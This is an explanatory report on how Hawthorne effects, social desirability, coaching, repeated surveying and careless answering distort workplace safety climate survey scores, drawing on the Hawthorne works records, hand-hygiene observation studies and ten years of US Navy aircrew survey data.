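# Hawthorne Effects, Social Desirability and Gaming in Safety Climate Surveys

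## What a safety climate survey measures

A safety climate survey is a questionnaire in which employees rate how seriously their workplace takes safety. Hospitals, refineries, mines, factories and naval air squadrons have all used them. Managers and researchers turn the answers into a score, which they use to find weak spots, compare sites, or show that a safety program has worked. Each of these uses assumes that the score changes if and only if safety changes.

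Safety climate is employees' shared perception, at the time of the survey, of how much priority safety gets in their workplace. *Use of Exploratory Factor Analysis to Identify Factors Influencing Safety Climate* (Judge, Mosher and Simpson) credits the first formal definition to Dov Zohar, an organisational psychologist who published a study of 20 Israeli factories in 1980. *Safety Climate in Organizations* (Griffin and Curcuruto, 2016), a review of the field, quotes Zohar's phrase "the molar and unified set of cognitions". "Molar" means taken as a whole. Workers notice many small things about their workplace and form one overall impression of where safety ranks.

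A perception, in this usage, describes the workplace. "The foreman lets us skip the checks when we are late" is a perception, while "accidents are mostly bad luck" is an attitude, and Griffin and Curcuruto exclude attitudes from safety climate. They also use the word "climate" only for perceptions that members of a group share. The priority of safety shows when it competes with something else. In *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, Zohar and Luria (2005) describe a supervisor who tells workers to disregard some safety procedures whenever production falls behind. The workers conclude that safety is a low priority, whatever the written policy.

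### Climate and culture

Safety culture refers to the more lasting values, assumptions and habits about safety that researchers take climate to reflect. People in the field often compare culture to an organisation's personality and climate to its mood. *Identifying and Addressing the Limitations of Safety Climate Surveys* (O'Connor, Buttrey and colleagues, 2011) takes the "mood" half of the comparison from a 1998 paper by Cox and Flin. The comparison helps explain why a survey in the week after a serious accident is rather weak evidence of culture, just as someone's mood on one day is rather weak evidence of their personality. It is limited, though, because a climate score averages hundreds of people who may disagree, whereas a mood belongs to one person.

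Griffin and Curcuruto observe that numerous studies of "safety culture" use questionnaires that measure climate. The best-known hospital survey in the United States, from the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), has "patient safety culture" in its title, but by the definitions above it measures climate. Studying culture takes other methods, such as the US Navy workshop O'Connor and colleagues describe, in which specially trained senior aviators spend time in a squadron, watch people work, talk with them informally and then hold focus groups.

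People run climate surveys for several reasons. AHRQ says it set up a database in 2006 because hospitals wanted to track their own results. Its *SOPS Hospital Database* lists a 2024 report covering 445 hospitals and more than 280,000 staff. Hospitals submit their data voluntarily. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the aims are to publish combined results and send each hospital a report on its strengths and areas for improvement. HASC, a Californian hospital association, invited another round of submissions this summer in *June 1 to 19 Share Your SOPS Hospital Survey Results* (2026). The US Navy has surveyed its aircrew since 2000, mainly to give each squadron's commanding officer a private picture of the squadron. Academic researchers run surveys to test theories. Zohar and Luria, for example, recruited 36 factories through a manufacturers' association and offered their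 managers a three-hour workshop in return.

### The items

A climate survey consists of statements, called items, and respondents mark how much they agree with each. Of the four examples below, the first three come from *The Development and Validation of a Cross-Industry Safety Climate Measure* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2017). The last, which concerns top management, is from Zohar and Luria.

- "Unsafe conditions are promptly corrected in my work area."
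- "My supervisor places a strong emphasis on workplace safety."
- "My co-workers always follow safety procedures."
- "Is strict about working safely when work falls behind schedule."

All four items are about someone or something other than the respondent. Older questionnaires also contain many items about the respondent, such as "I work safely." Beus and colleagues gathered 1,504 items from 62 published questionnaires and discarded 570 (38%) that did not fit the definition of safety climate. Some concerned the respondent ("I regularly contribute to our safety efforts"). Others expressed a personal belief, had no direct link to safety, or described the job ("My job is hazardous"). People in dangerous jobs, such as bomb disposal, would agree with that last item however good their safety climate was.

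A worker who responds to "I work safely" is rating their own conduct and has an obvious reason to rate it kindly. Averaging the answers of 400 such workers gives an average self-assessment, which differs from a shared perception of the organisation. Items about management avoid this problem but have a milder one, since criticising a supervisor on paper can feel disloyal or risky. Beus and colleagues allowed for this in their statistics, reasoning that respondents might prefer not to rate their leaders or co-workers poorly.

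Questionnaires also differ in whose behaviour they cover. Zohar and Luria wrote 16 items about top management and 16 about the direct supervisor, and the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.41. Staff can therefore trust top management on safety but not their own supervisor.

### From answers to a score

Respondents usually rate each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A climate score can be the average of these ratings, as in Zohar and Luria's study, where factories averaged 3.69 on the items about top management. It can also be the percentage of favourable answers, meaning 4s and 5s on a positively worded item. AHRQ's *Surveys On Patient Safety Culture (SOPS) Hospital Survey 2.0* (2024) reports these as "percent positive" scores. In a sample feedback report from AHRQ, the hospital's average is 65% and the database average is 71%. The report includes the same comparison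 for each topic, such as 51% against 58% on staffing.

The mean score and the percentage of favourable answers can disagree. If ten people all answer 4, the mean is 4.0 and the score is 100% favourable. If five answer 5 and five answer 3, the mean is still 4.0 but the score is 50% favourable. The percentage changes only when an answer crosses the line between 3 and 4, so a campaign that moves staff from 3 to 4 raises it, while one that moves staff from 1 to 3 does not. The mean treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, and nobody knows whether it is. O'Connor and colleagues class this as an error that enough responses can fix, which seems doubtful, because more responses would not make unequal steps equal.

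Since climate is a property of groups, researchers then average the answers over a work group, a department or a whole site, and check first that the members agree well enough for the average to mean something. The usual index compares the spread of a group's answers with the spread that would appear if people ticked boxes at random. On a five-point scale with every box equally likely, random ticking has a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 2. For a single item, then:

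agreement = 1 − (variance of the group's answers ÷ 2)

The index of agreement within a group is 1 when everyone gives the same answer and 0 when people tick at random. Zohar and Luria mention 0.70 as a threshold, and their groups had a median of 0.80 on the items about supervisors. When the index is calculated for a whole questionnaire, it rises steeply with the number of items. If answers have a variance of 1 on every item, a group scores 0.50 on one item and 0.97 on 30 items. The medians of 0.97 to 0.99 that Beus and colleagues report for their 30 items are therefore weaker evidence of agreement than they appear. In the same data, membership of a work group accounted for only 22% of the variation in individuals' answers.

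A high score on any index of within-crew agreement can reflect shared perceptions or coached answers, and the index can't show which. If a foreman tells his crew to tick "agree" on every item, agreement within the crew goes up.

The response rate is the share of those invited who answer. Zohar and Luria reached 88% among 3,952 production workers. Workers filled in the forms anonymously during paid time, researchers collected them on the spot, and management could not find out who had taken part. The Navy's survey had a rate of 75.5%. Across the American hospitals in the 2024 database, the average was 52%, according to *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores*, a summary from AONL, an association of nurse leaders. At 52%, the score leaves out nearly half of those invited, and their views may differ from those of the people who answered.

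### What goes into an observed score

Scores move for reasons other than climate, and it helps to write the reasons down as a sum:

observed score = true climate + reaction to measurement + expected answers + coaching + selection + random error

- True climate is the score the group would get if every member answered, with care and candour, on an ordinary day. Whether that score predicts injuries is a separate question.
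- Reaction to measurement covers any change in people or in their answers that the measuring itself causes. Staff may take more care in the weeks when they know somebody is studying them, or tick one box throughout because this is their fifth survey of the year.
- Expected answers come from the tendency to make oneself or one's group look good, which psychologists call social desirability.
- Coaching means that someone tells staff which answers to give, or signals it.
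- Selection is the effect of who receives the questionnaire, when and how, and of who bothers to return it.
- Random error is everything that pushes single answers up or down by chance, such as a misread item or a bad night's sleep.

The sum is a simplification. Its terms overlap, since a coached worker is also giving an expected answer, and a score of 95% has little room to rise. A survey gives only the total, so separating the terms takes further evidence, such as a comparison group (a similar group that takes the same survey but does not receive the program).

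Unlike systematic error, random error has no particular direction, so it averages out. For a percentage score, the typical size of the chance error is at most the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of respondents. Quadrupling the number of respondents halves this limit. At a score of 68%, it is 4.7 percentage points with 100 respondents, 2.3 with 400 and 1.2 with 1,600.

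Unlike random error, each of the four terms between true climate and random error can push many people's answers in the same direction. If staff flatter their managers by 5 points on average, the score is 5 points too high whether 100 or 1,600 people respond. The larger survey reduces only the random error. O'Connor and colleagues analysed 110,014 completed Navy questionnaires. With that many independent responses, chance error on any percentage would be under 0.2 points, but they still concluded that the data contained substantial non-random error.

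Careless answering often causes error that is not random. Beus and colleagues planted five absurd items in an online survey of 1,505 paid volunteers, one of them "My supervisor insists that we vandalize company property." Only 562 people, or 37%, passed the check by disagreeing with at least three of the five. Somebody who answers "agree" to everything raises the percentage of favourable answers on every ordinary item. The volunteers came from a research panel and had 133 climate items to get through, so the failure rate in a real workplace may well be lower, but the error would be in the same direction.

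### An invented example

The rest of this report uses a hypothetical site with 400 staff as a running example. Its climate score is 68% favourable in year one and 76% in year two.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the 8-point rise if all 400 people answered both times. The typical chance error on the difference between the two scores would then be at most 3.2 points, and the rise is two and a half times that. If only 200 people answered each year, the typical error could be as large as 4.5 points, and chance would be much harder to rule out.

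The 8-point rise equals the change in true climate plus the change in each of the other terms that make up the score. A constant bias cancels out. If staff flattered the site by 10 points in both years, both scores are wrong but the difference between them is right. A bias that differs between the two surveys, or between two sites that managers are comparing, distorts the comparison. True climate may not have changed at all, and staff may simply have worked out by year two what management hoped to see. Or true climate may have risen by 12 points, while staff who had come to trust the survey's anonymity rated their managers 4 points more harshly than they had dared to the year before.

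## The Hawthorne effect and what it means for a survey

The term "Hawthorne effect" usually means a change in people's behaviour that comes from knowing they are being studied or observed. The name comes from the Hawthorne factory near Chicago, where researchers ran experiments on workers between 1924 and 1933. The factory's records do not support the textbook story that output rose whatever the researchers did, even when they made conditions worse. People often use the name for any reaction to measurement, which covers several effects that have little in common. The differences matter for a climate survey, because some of these effects make a workplace safer for a while and others change only the answers.

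### What happened at the Hawthorne works

The Hawthorne works made telephone equipment for the Western Electric Company and employed about 35,000 people. In 1924 the company and the National Research Council, a US scientific body, began testing whether better lighting would make workers more productive. Levitt and List (2009) describe the tests in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?* Engineers varied the electric light in three departments, where women assembled relays (switches used in telephone exchanges) and wound coils of wire. They raised the light from 4 foot-candles to as much as 36. In the last phase they moved one group to a room with blacked-out windows and lowered the light in steps from 11.5 foot-candles to 1.4.

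A longer experiment began in April 1927, when researchers moved five relay assemblers into a separate room. They studied the women for 270 weeks and varied their rest breaks, working hours and pay system. Output improved. According to Franke and Kaul's *The Hawthorne Experiments* (1978), the original researchers attributed the improvement mostly to better relations among the women and with their supervisors, and thought the changes in working conditions had done little.

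The psychologist John French introduced the phrase "Hawthorne effect" in a 1953 textbook, where he wrote that the increases in the relay room were "related only to the special social position and social treatment they received". *Was There a Hawthorne Effect?* (Jones, 1992) notes that French cited only a 1939 account of the experiments, which contains no statistical analysis beyond simple correlations. Many later accounts credit the term to the sociologist Henry Landsberger, who wrote about the experiments in 1958, but *Is it time to ditch the Hawthorne Effect?* (Jarrett, 2008) summarises a paper by Mecca Chiesa and Sandy Hobbs that traces it to French. According to Scientific American's *The Hawthorne effect*, Landsberger concluded that the effect came from the bias of the people who created it rather than from the facts.

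### What the records contain

Experts believed the records of the lighting tests were lost until Levitt and List found them in archives in Milwaukee and Boston. The engineers had changed the lighting on Sundays, when the factory was closed, so every new level of light began on a Monday. Output rose sharply on those Mondays, but it rose just as sharply on Mondays when the lighting stayed the same, because output was always very low on Saturdays. Anyone who compared the last day under the old lighting with the first day under the new would have seen a jump every time. After allowing for the day of the week, the weather and other factors, Levitt and List found no significant change in output on the day of a lighting change or the day after.

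The longer trends are harder to interpret. In the first year, output in all three departments rose to about 10% above its starting level, while output per worker across the plant was growing about 1.4% a year. Later the engineers experimented in only one department, where output peaked at about 20% above its starting level. But output also rose substantially in the other two, where they had stopped changing the lighting.

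Levitt and List found that output was 3–4% higher during the experiments, but the difference disappeared when they compared only days in the same room, month and year. This stricter comparison can detect a sudden jump when an experiment starts or stops, but it would miss a gradual rise in morale over a year. A small, slow effect therefore remains possible.

The relay room has had more attention. Franke and Kaul published the first statistical analysis, which covered 23 experimental periods, and reported that measured conditions explained about 90% of the variation in output. The main ones were management's replacement of two of the five women, the Great Depression and the quality of the raw materials. The 90% is less impressive than it sounds, because a good fit is easy to get with 23 data points and a dozen candidate explanations. The Depression also began partway through the study and outlasted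 it, so a model will attribute to it the effects of anything else that changed after 1929.

Jones used weekly figures instead. He counted 24 weeks in which the researchers made a major change, and 88 weeks if he included every change in conditions. If people work harder because they are part of an experiment, output should rise around those weeks whatever the change is. But average output was slightly lower in the week of a change than in the week before, and Jones concluded that the data contain "slender or no evidence" of a Hawthorne effect.

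His analysis can't rule out that the move to a special room, and the attention that came with it, raised output for the whole five years. As Jones acknowledges, there was one room and no control group, so the study gives essentially one observation of the move's effect. The women also had fewer types of relay to assemble and more help with laying out parts after the move, and from the eighth week the company based their pay on the output of their own small group. Any of these changes could have raised output.

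Jones also cites evidence that the two women whom management replaced had been holding back their output on purpose. They had been under observation for about nine months by then, so observation evidently doesn't always make people work harder.

### What later studies found

The Hawthorne data contain little sign of the effect, but it might still exist elsewhere. In *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014) collected the 19 studies they could find that were designed to test for it: eight randomised trials, five studies with weaker control groups and six observational studies. All but one came from health research. Twelve found a statistically significant effect of some kind, and five clearly found none.

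Fourteen of the studies measured a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone attended a screening test. Pooling them gave an odds ratio of 1.17, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.06 to 1.30. At that ratio, if 50% of people do something when nobody is studying them, about 54% do it when somebody is. The effect looks smaller in the randomised trials, which have a stronger design. They gave an odds ratio of 1.06, and the interval (0.98 to 1.14) includes 1, the value for no effect.

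Results also vary widely around the average. By the review's estimate, about 93% of the variation between them goes beyond what chance would produce. In one study, ten paediatricians prescribed antibiotics inappropriately in 46% of viral cases when unobserved and in 17% when researchers recorded the consultation. In another, obstetricians estimated babies' weights equally accurately whether or not they knew somebody was checking, with about 68% of estimates within 10% of the birth weight. This difference is roughly what one would expect, since doctors have more control over what they prescribe than over how accurately they estimate weight.

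McCambridge and colleagues concluded that "there is no single Hawthorne effect" and advised researchers to stop using the term without qualification. They suggested "research participation effects" as a starting point and wanted researchers to specify what they did to participants. They also suspected that authors mostly use the term to explain results that surprised or disappointed them.

Their advice seems right, but the pooled figure is a poor guide to climate surveys, because the review covers only behaviour and a climate score consists of people's opinions. The reviewers say the effects on thoughts and feelings, which they left out, might be greater.

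### Four effects under one name

At least four different things go by the name "Hawthorne effect", and each affects a survey differently.

Answering questions can change how people behave. In one trial in the review, 11 of 123 men who filled in a questionnaire went on to have a prostate cancer test, compared with 2 of 126 who did not fill one in. In another, 95% of Swedes interviewed before an election voted, compared with 93% of those interviewed afterwards. A safety survey could have a similar effect. A worker asked whether unsafe conditions are promptly corrected may notice a blocked fire exit the next morning and report it. The site is then safer, but the score stays the same because the worker has already handed in the form. The next score could even fall, because the worker now notices more problems.

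Extra attention can make people feel valued, which was French's original idea. The closest test of this in the review is a small dental trial with 20 adolescents in each group. After six months, the average plaque score was 52 in the experimental group and 79 in the group that had the usual care. McCambridge and colleagues note that the trial also involved a placebo effect, so attention may not explain the whole gap. In a workplace, staff who feel valued may take more care, although the Hawthorne data are weak evidence for this. They may also rate their managers more generously in the survey, which seems more likely because the attention comes from management and most climate items are about management.

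People also guess what researchers hope to find. Psychologists call the cues that they pick up "demand characteristics". One story from Hawthorne, which Jones recounts, is a good example. An electrician pretended to alter the lighting but replaced the bulbs with others of the same power, and the women then commented on whether they preferred the old light or the new. In the same way, staff who have just sat through a safety campaign can work out what answers its organisers would like, and the score can rise while the site is exactly as dangerous as before. (Wanting to look good is a separate motive, since someone can guess what researchers want without caring how they come across.)

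The size of this effect outside the laboratory is unknown. For *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings*, McCambridge, de Bruin and Witton (2012) searched for evidence and found only seven studies, six of them observational.

Finally, most people use "Hawthorne effect" to mean that people work differently when somebody is watching. Nobody is watched through an anonymous questionnaire, so this effect matters mainly when a survey coincides with a site visit or an audit. It then changes both safety and the answers. Suppose a crew wears its harnesses all week because an inspector is on site, and the questionnaire arrives on Friday. The site is safer that week, and crew members can truthfully agree that their co-workers always follow safety procedures.

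### Hand washing with and without an observer

The best evidence on how being watched affects behaviour comes from hospitals, where auditors check whether staff clean their hands when they should, for example before touching a patient. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2018) compared open with secret observation over 15 months in a Taiwanese teaching hospital. The 38 open observers were mostly nurses. The 93 secret observers, mostly medical students, memorised what they saw in a simple code and wrote it down soon afterwards. Both groups had nearly identical training and had to pass the same test.

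The researchers then paired occasions recorded by an open observer with occasions recorded by a secret one, matching them on occupation, department, type of location and time of day. Across 3,047 pairs, staff cleaned their hands 78% of the time in front of open observers and 55% in front of secret ones.

Some of that gap may come from the observers. A student who writes from memory could miss a quick hand rub. An electronic system avoids this problem, because it counts in the same way whether or not an auditor is there. *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (2014) is an eight-month study of this kind in two hospital units, where the system logged every use of a dispenser and also tracked the auditors' movements. Its main results were:

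- Staff used each dispenser within an auditor's sight 3.75 times an hour.
- Dispensers out of sight at the same time had 1.48 uses an hour.
- The dispensers within sight had had 1.07 uses an hour the week before, and 1.50 in the few minutes before the auditor arrived.
- Inside patients' rooms, there was no significant change.

The system did not record whether each use was necessary, so these figures are not compliance rates. But the rise began when the auditor arrived and appeared only where the auditor could see, which is hard to explain except as a response to being watched.

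In *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations as a method for measuring*, Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026) used Wi-Fi dispensers in a German intensive care unit to see how long the effect lasts. A student openly observed two rooms for two and a half hours on each of ten mornings. Staff used the dispensers 3.9 times per patient per hour on those mornings and 2.6 times on mornings without the student. Usage returned to its normal level as soon as the student left.

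The student recorded 70% compliance. Rahe and colleagues reduce this by 24% and estimate that everyday compliance is about 53%. That correction looks too small, because a fall from 3.9 to 2.6 is a third, which would put everyday compliance at about 47%. The study also covers only the morning shift on one unit. Still, the hospital had been running hand-hygiene programs for years, so its staff evidently knew what to do and did it more often when someone was watching.

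The size of the reaction differs between groups, so the bias does not cancel out when they are compared. In Wu and colleagues' data, open observation raised nurses' compliance from 54% to 84% and physicians' from 57% to 68%. Someone with only the open figures would conclude that nurses were 16 points better than physicians and would probably send the physicians for training. Under secret observation, physicians were 3 points ahead, a gap small enough to be chance.

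There is also no obvious way to predict who will react more. An earlier study that Wu and colleagues discuss found a larger reaction in high-performing units, perhaps because staff there take pride in their work. In Wu and colleagues' own hospital, intensive care had higher compliance than the wards and clinics but a smaller reaction. An analyst therefore can't take an average correction from the literature and apply it to each department.

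### When the improvement is real

A higher score can give false comfort when behaviour later reverts or answers mislead, but sometimes a survey does make a workplace better. Suppose the questionnaire at the example site with 400 staff includes the item "Unsafe conditions are promptly corrected in my work area." Supervisors see the form in advance and spend two weeks repairing guard rails, and staff then truthfully agree with the item. The survey caused the improvement, so this is measurement reactivity. It is also a Hawthorne effect in the loose sense, because the supervisors acted because they knew that staff would rate them.

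The score is still correct, at least on that item, but managers may explain it wrongly. If the site also ran a training course that year, they may credit the course with a rise that the questionnaire caused. They might then buy the course for another site, skip the survey there and see no improvement.

Whether the climate as a whole has improved depends on what happens when safety competes with something else. If the supervisors who repaired the rails still tell people to skip checks when work is late, the climate is much the same despite the better rails. If they found that they liked fixing things promptly and carried on, the climate has improved, even though a questionnaire started the change.

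A harder case is a site where the survey makes staff feel listened to, and they rate management higher for a month. The higher ratings can be accurate, because climate is a perception. If staff believe during that month that management puts safety first, the climate is better that month, even if the belief later turns out to be wrong.

The score is misleading if staff feel warmer towards their managers but their view of safety hasn't changed. One way to check is to look at items that require recent evidence. If ratings rise for "Is strict about working safely when work falls behind schedule", but no work has fallen behind schedule since the last survey, staff have seen nothing to justify the change, and goodwill is the likelier explanation. A rise in ratings of the canteen and the car park would also suggest goodwill.

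The remaining possibility is a real change that fades. In one of the observational studies in the 2014 review, outpatients rated the quality of their care after seeing a clinician. Ratings rose by 13% when researchers sat in on the consultations, and returned to their earlier level within 10 to 15 consultations. As far as anyone can tell, the patients answered honestly, and the questionnaires recorded a temporary improvement in their care.

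Whether a score like that is biased depends on what it is supposed to estimate. The patients' ratings accurately described the consultations they had just had, but not the clinic in an ordinary month. Suppose the example site's true climate in year two is 68% for 48 weeks and 76% for the four weeks around the survey, which averages 68.6% over the year. A reported score of 76% is then accurate for the month of the survey but more than 7 points too high for the year.

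Managers nearly always want to know about the whole year, so for their purposes a real but temporary change is a bias. A comparison group that took the same survey would help if its staff reacted to the same extent, but the hand-washing data are a reason not to assume this.

Wu and colleagues mention that hospitals could use the effect deliberately, by observing staff often so that they wash their hands more. Patients benefit while the effect lasts, but if it ends when the observer leaves, as it did in the German unit, the hospital has to keep observing. It also needs another way, such as electronic counting, to find out what staff do when no one is observing them.

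To find out whether its rise had faded, the example site could survey staff again three months later, at a time without visits or campaigns. It would have to ask nearly everyone. If a random 100 staff answered the second survey, the typical chance error on the difference between the two scores would be about 5 points, so a real fall of 8 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. Being surveyed again can also affect how staff answer.

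## How repeated and compulsory surveys change the answers

Staff who take a safety climate survey a second time have already seen the questions, which may have made them pay more attention to safety. Staff may also have changed their minds about what deserves a 4 out of 5, or grown tired of the survey. Any of these can change the score while safety stays the same, though not all in the same direction.

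### Questions that change behaviour

Psychologists call it the "question-behaviour effect" when asking people about something changes what they do, as with the Swedish voters. *Using the question-behavior effect to change multiple health behaviors* cites a study in which researchers asked students whether they intended to exercise, and the students reported 12% more exercise two months later.

One proposed explanation is that asking about a subject draws attention to it. That would fit the earlier example of the worker who reports a blocked fire exit the morning after a survey. Having noticed more hazards, the worker may also give a lower rating next time.

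The size of the effect is disputed. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) pooled 116 published tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. If half of a group would do something anyway, an effect of that size raises the share to roughly 61%. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) pooled only randomised trials on health, 43 in all, and found an average effect of 0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.09. That would raise the share from half to about 53%.

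Even 0.06 may be too high. Researchers registered six of the trials, with about 59,000 participants, before starting them, which makes a disappointing result harder to hide. Those six gave an effect of −0.02, with an interval (−0.07 to 0.04) that includes zero, while the other 37 gave 0.09. Miles and colleagues also found statistical signs of publication bias, but still concluded that the effect is genuine, "albeit small and inconsistently found". The preregistered trials seem the better guide, although six trials on subjects as different as drinking and organ donation can't rule out an effect on a particular behaviour. Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016), who wrote the 2020 review with Miles, had already argued in a commentary on the larger estimate that the case for using the effect in public health was limited.

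Wood and colleagues found larger effects for behaviours that are easy and socially desirable, and reporting a hazard is both at many sites. But they reviewed questions about what people themselves intend or expect to do, while most climate items are about managers and co-workers. The effect of a climate survey on behaviour is therefore probably near the low end of these estimates. If an effect of 0.06 carried over to the answers at the example site with 400 staff, it would raise a score of 68% to about 70%.

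### Separating the first survey from the program

Researchers can use a Solomon four-group design, named after the psychologist Richard Solomon, to measure how taking a first survey affects later answers. They randomly assign people or sites to four groups. One group takes the first survey and then goes through the program, one gets only the program, one takes only the first survey, and one gets neither. All four groups then take a final survey. The table gives invented scores on that final survey, with 400 staff in each group.

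| | Survey in year one | No survey in year one |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 76% | 72% |
| No program | 70% | 68% |

If the group with both the survey and the program scored 68% in year one, its managers would see a rise of 8 points and credit the program. An ordinary trial would compare the two groups in the left-hand column, which both took the first survey, and put the program's effect at 6 points. The difference in the right-hand column is 4 points, which is the effect a company should expect if it buys the program for a site it hasn't surveyed.

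The first survey alone added 2 points (70% against 68%). The remaining 2 of the 8 points are an interaction effect, meaning they appear only where staff had both the survey and the program. Staff who have already answered questions about shortcuts might listen harder when a trainer talks about them, for example, or might recognise in the training the answers the survey's designers wanted.

Such studies are rare, partly because interactions are hard to detect. With 400 staff per group, the typical chance error on the 2-point interaction is about 4.5 points. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 8,000 staff per group, and more if people at the same site tend to answer alike. The design can show that the first survey changed the final score, but not whether it changed the workplace or only the answers.

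*Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?* (McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues, 2011) found ten eligible studies of this kind, and their results were mixed. The one closest to workplace safety involved 837 American construction workers exposed to loud noise. Training with a video and hands-on practice increased their use of ear protection. Answering a questionnaire beforehand made no detectable difference, with or without the training.

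Two of the other studies point in opposite directions. In one, Norwegian secondary school students learned to teach their peers about sex. Six months later, 70% of the trained students who had filled in a questionnaire beforehand had used a condom the last time they had sex, compared with 43% of the trained students who had not filled one in. Among untrained students the figures were 51% and 52%. This suggests the training worked only on students who had answered the questions first, but the smallest group had 49 people and the difference was no longer significant after a year. In a study of Cherokee women, a health education program raised attendance at cervical screening by 13 percentage points among women who had not been interviewed beforehand and by 6 points among those who had, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

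All ten studies measured behaviour, and a first survey may well have more influence on how staff answer the same questions a second time.

Unequal surveying is easier to avoid. *Bias due to MEasurement Reactions In Trials to improve health (MERIT)*, a research plan on this subject, warns of bias when researchers measure one group in a trial more often than another. Safety programs often come with extra questionnaires to track progress. If the program sites answer one every month and the comparison sites answer one a year, the difference between their results includes the effect of eleven extra surveys.

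### When standards rise

A fitter rates the item "Unsafe conditions are promptly corrected in my work area" a 4 because the maintenance team usually repairs a leaking pump within a week. She then learns on a training course that a leak of that kind should be isolated the same day. Meanwhile, her managers cut the usual repair time to three days. On the next survey she gives the item a 3 because she now expects faster action, even though her workplace is safer. If 40 of the 400 staff at the example site changed their answers in the same way, the percentage of favourable answers on that item would fall by 10 points.

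A response shift is a change in what respondents understand by a question or a rating. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* traces the idea partly to a 1976 paper on organisational change by Golembiewski, and the term to Howard and colleagues in 1979. Howard's group had studied a program meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, although they said in interviews that the program was beneficial. Howard's explanation was that they had learned what dogmatism was and now judged themselves more strictly.

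Researchers now commonly distinguish three kinds of response shift, following a 1999 definition that appears in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*. The fitter's shift is a recalibration, because her standard for a 4 has moved. In a reprioritisation, people give more weight to some part of the subject, as when a crew starts to care more about near misses than about tidy walkways. In a reconceptualisation, the meaning of the subject changes, so "safety" comes to include tiredness or bullying.

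Howard and colleagues proposed a way to measure the shift. After the program, researchers also ask people to rate how things were before it. Suppose the fitter now gives her old workplace a 2. Then:

- The change in her ratings is 3 − 4 = −1.
- The improvement by her new standard is 3 − 2 = +1.
- The response shift is 2 − 4 = −2.

The observed change is the sum of the other two. This calculation relies on the fitter's memory of a workplace she last rated months ago. She may also want to believe that the course she has just taken was worth the time, and so remember the past as worse than it was. Her rating of the past can then exaggerate the improvement as easily as the ordinary comparison can hide it.

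Ubel, Peeters and Smith (2010), in *Abandoning the language of "response shift"*, object that the term covers both measurement error and real change. They write about quality of life, but the objection applies fairly well to climate, which is itself a perception. If the fitter believes that her managers care about safety as much as ever and just uses the number 4 more sparingly, her lower rating is an error. If the course convinced her that managers who leave a leak for three days can't care much, her perception of their priorities has changed, and true climate has fallen even though repairs are faster. She gives a rating of 3 in both cases, and only a conversation with her would show which had happened.

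There is little evidence from real surveys. *How Safety Culture Surveys Influence the Quality and Safety of Healthcare Organisations* (Bethune, Ball and colleagues, 2023) studied 15 English health and care units that took a survey, discussed the results with trained facilitators, and took it again 12 to 18 months later. In interviews, staff described clear improvements, but scores hardly changed except in the general practices, where they rose on three of the seven topics. A hospital emergency department used its results to argue for more staff and got them, but the share of its respondents with a positive view of safety climate fell from 36% to 31%.

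Bethune and colleagues suggest that staff may have raised their threshold for what counts as safe (a changed "mental set point"), that the interval was too short, or that the survey missed what mattered. Chance could also explain the emergency department's 5-point fall, since the typical chance error with 113 and 151 respondents is about 6 points. Some of the second group were presumably new, and the people who volunteered for interviews may have been those who liked the project. The study is consistent with response shift but can't establish it.

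### Answering with little thought

Satisficing means giving an acceptable answer with little thought. One item in the US Navy's survey of its aircrew reads "Within my command, good communications flow exists up and down the chain of command." A careful respondent has to remember how orders reached the crew and what happened to complaints sent up, weigh the two if they differ, and pick a rating. It is much quicker to tick "agree" because the statement sounds reasonable.

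O'Connor and colleagues list conditions that encourage this, and safety climate surveys meet most of them. The surveys are long, with 18 questionnaires in an earlier review averaging 61 items. Respondents often see no result. Naval commanders, for instance, did not have to show their squadrons the findings. People who answer many surveys also get tired of them (survey fatigue), and naval aviators had to complete several besides the one on safety.

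A rise in careless answering can look like either progress or decline, depending on which box people tick when they stop thinking. Suppose 8% of the staff at the example site tick the same box for every question, and the rest give a score of 68% favourable. If the 8% all tick "agree", the score rises to 70.6%. If they all tick the neutral 3, it falls to 62.6%.

Some questionnaires include negatively worded items, such as "Command leaders permit cutting corners to get a job done," to catch people who give every item the same rating. Analysts reverse the ratings on these items before averaging, so that a 5 becomes a 1. Someone who ticks 4 on everything then gets a 4 on the positive items and a 2 on the negative ones, and analysts can see the contradiction. But negative wording also confuses people who are trying to answer properly.

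The Navy's questionnaire had five negatively worded items. After reverse scoring, 16% of the ratings on them were a 1 or a 2, compared with about 4.5% across the whole questionnaire. They made up roughly 9% of all answers but 34% of all the 1s. O'Connor and colleagues attributed this at least partly to confusion. Some of it could be honest discontent, since two of the five items are about too few experienced people and too many commitments, and aircrew also gave low ratings to positively worded items about resources and flying hours. The two explanations are hard to separate, and dropping the negative items, as the researchers did for most of their analysis, also removes a useful check on carelessness.

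### Ten years of answers from US naval aircrew

The Navy data are the most detailed evidence available here on how repetition and compulsion affect a safety climate survey. Aircrew completed 110,014 anonymous online questionnaires, each with 61 items, from 2000 to 2009. The survey was voluntary until October 2004, when an admiral ordered every squadron to complete it twice a year, and again within 30 days of a change of commander.

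O'Connor and colleagues had planned to test whether the items grouped into the topics they were supposed to measure, but dropped the plan when they saw the data. Their main analysis uses 52 items, leaving out the five negative ones and four others that received many low ratings.

In about 8,800 questionnaires (8.0%), the respondent gave all 52 items the same rating. In another 24.9%, the respondent used only two of the five ratings. More than half of the questionnaires had the same rating on at least 40 items. Some of these answers may be sincere, since a contented aviator in a good squadron could agree with nearly everything, but it is harder to believe that thousands of people each held exactly the same opinion on all 52 items.

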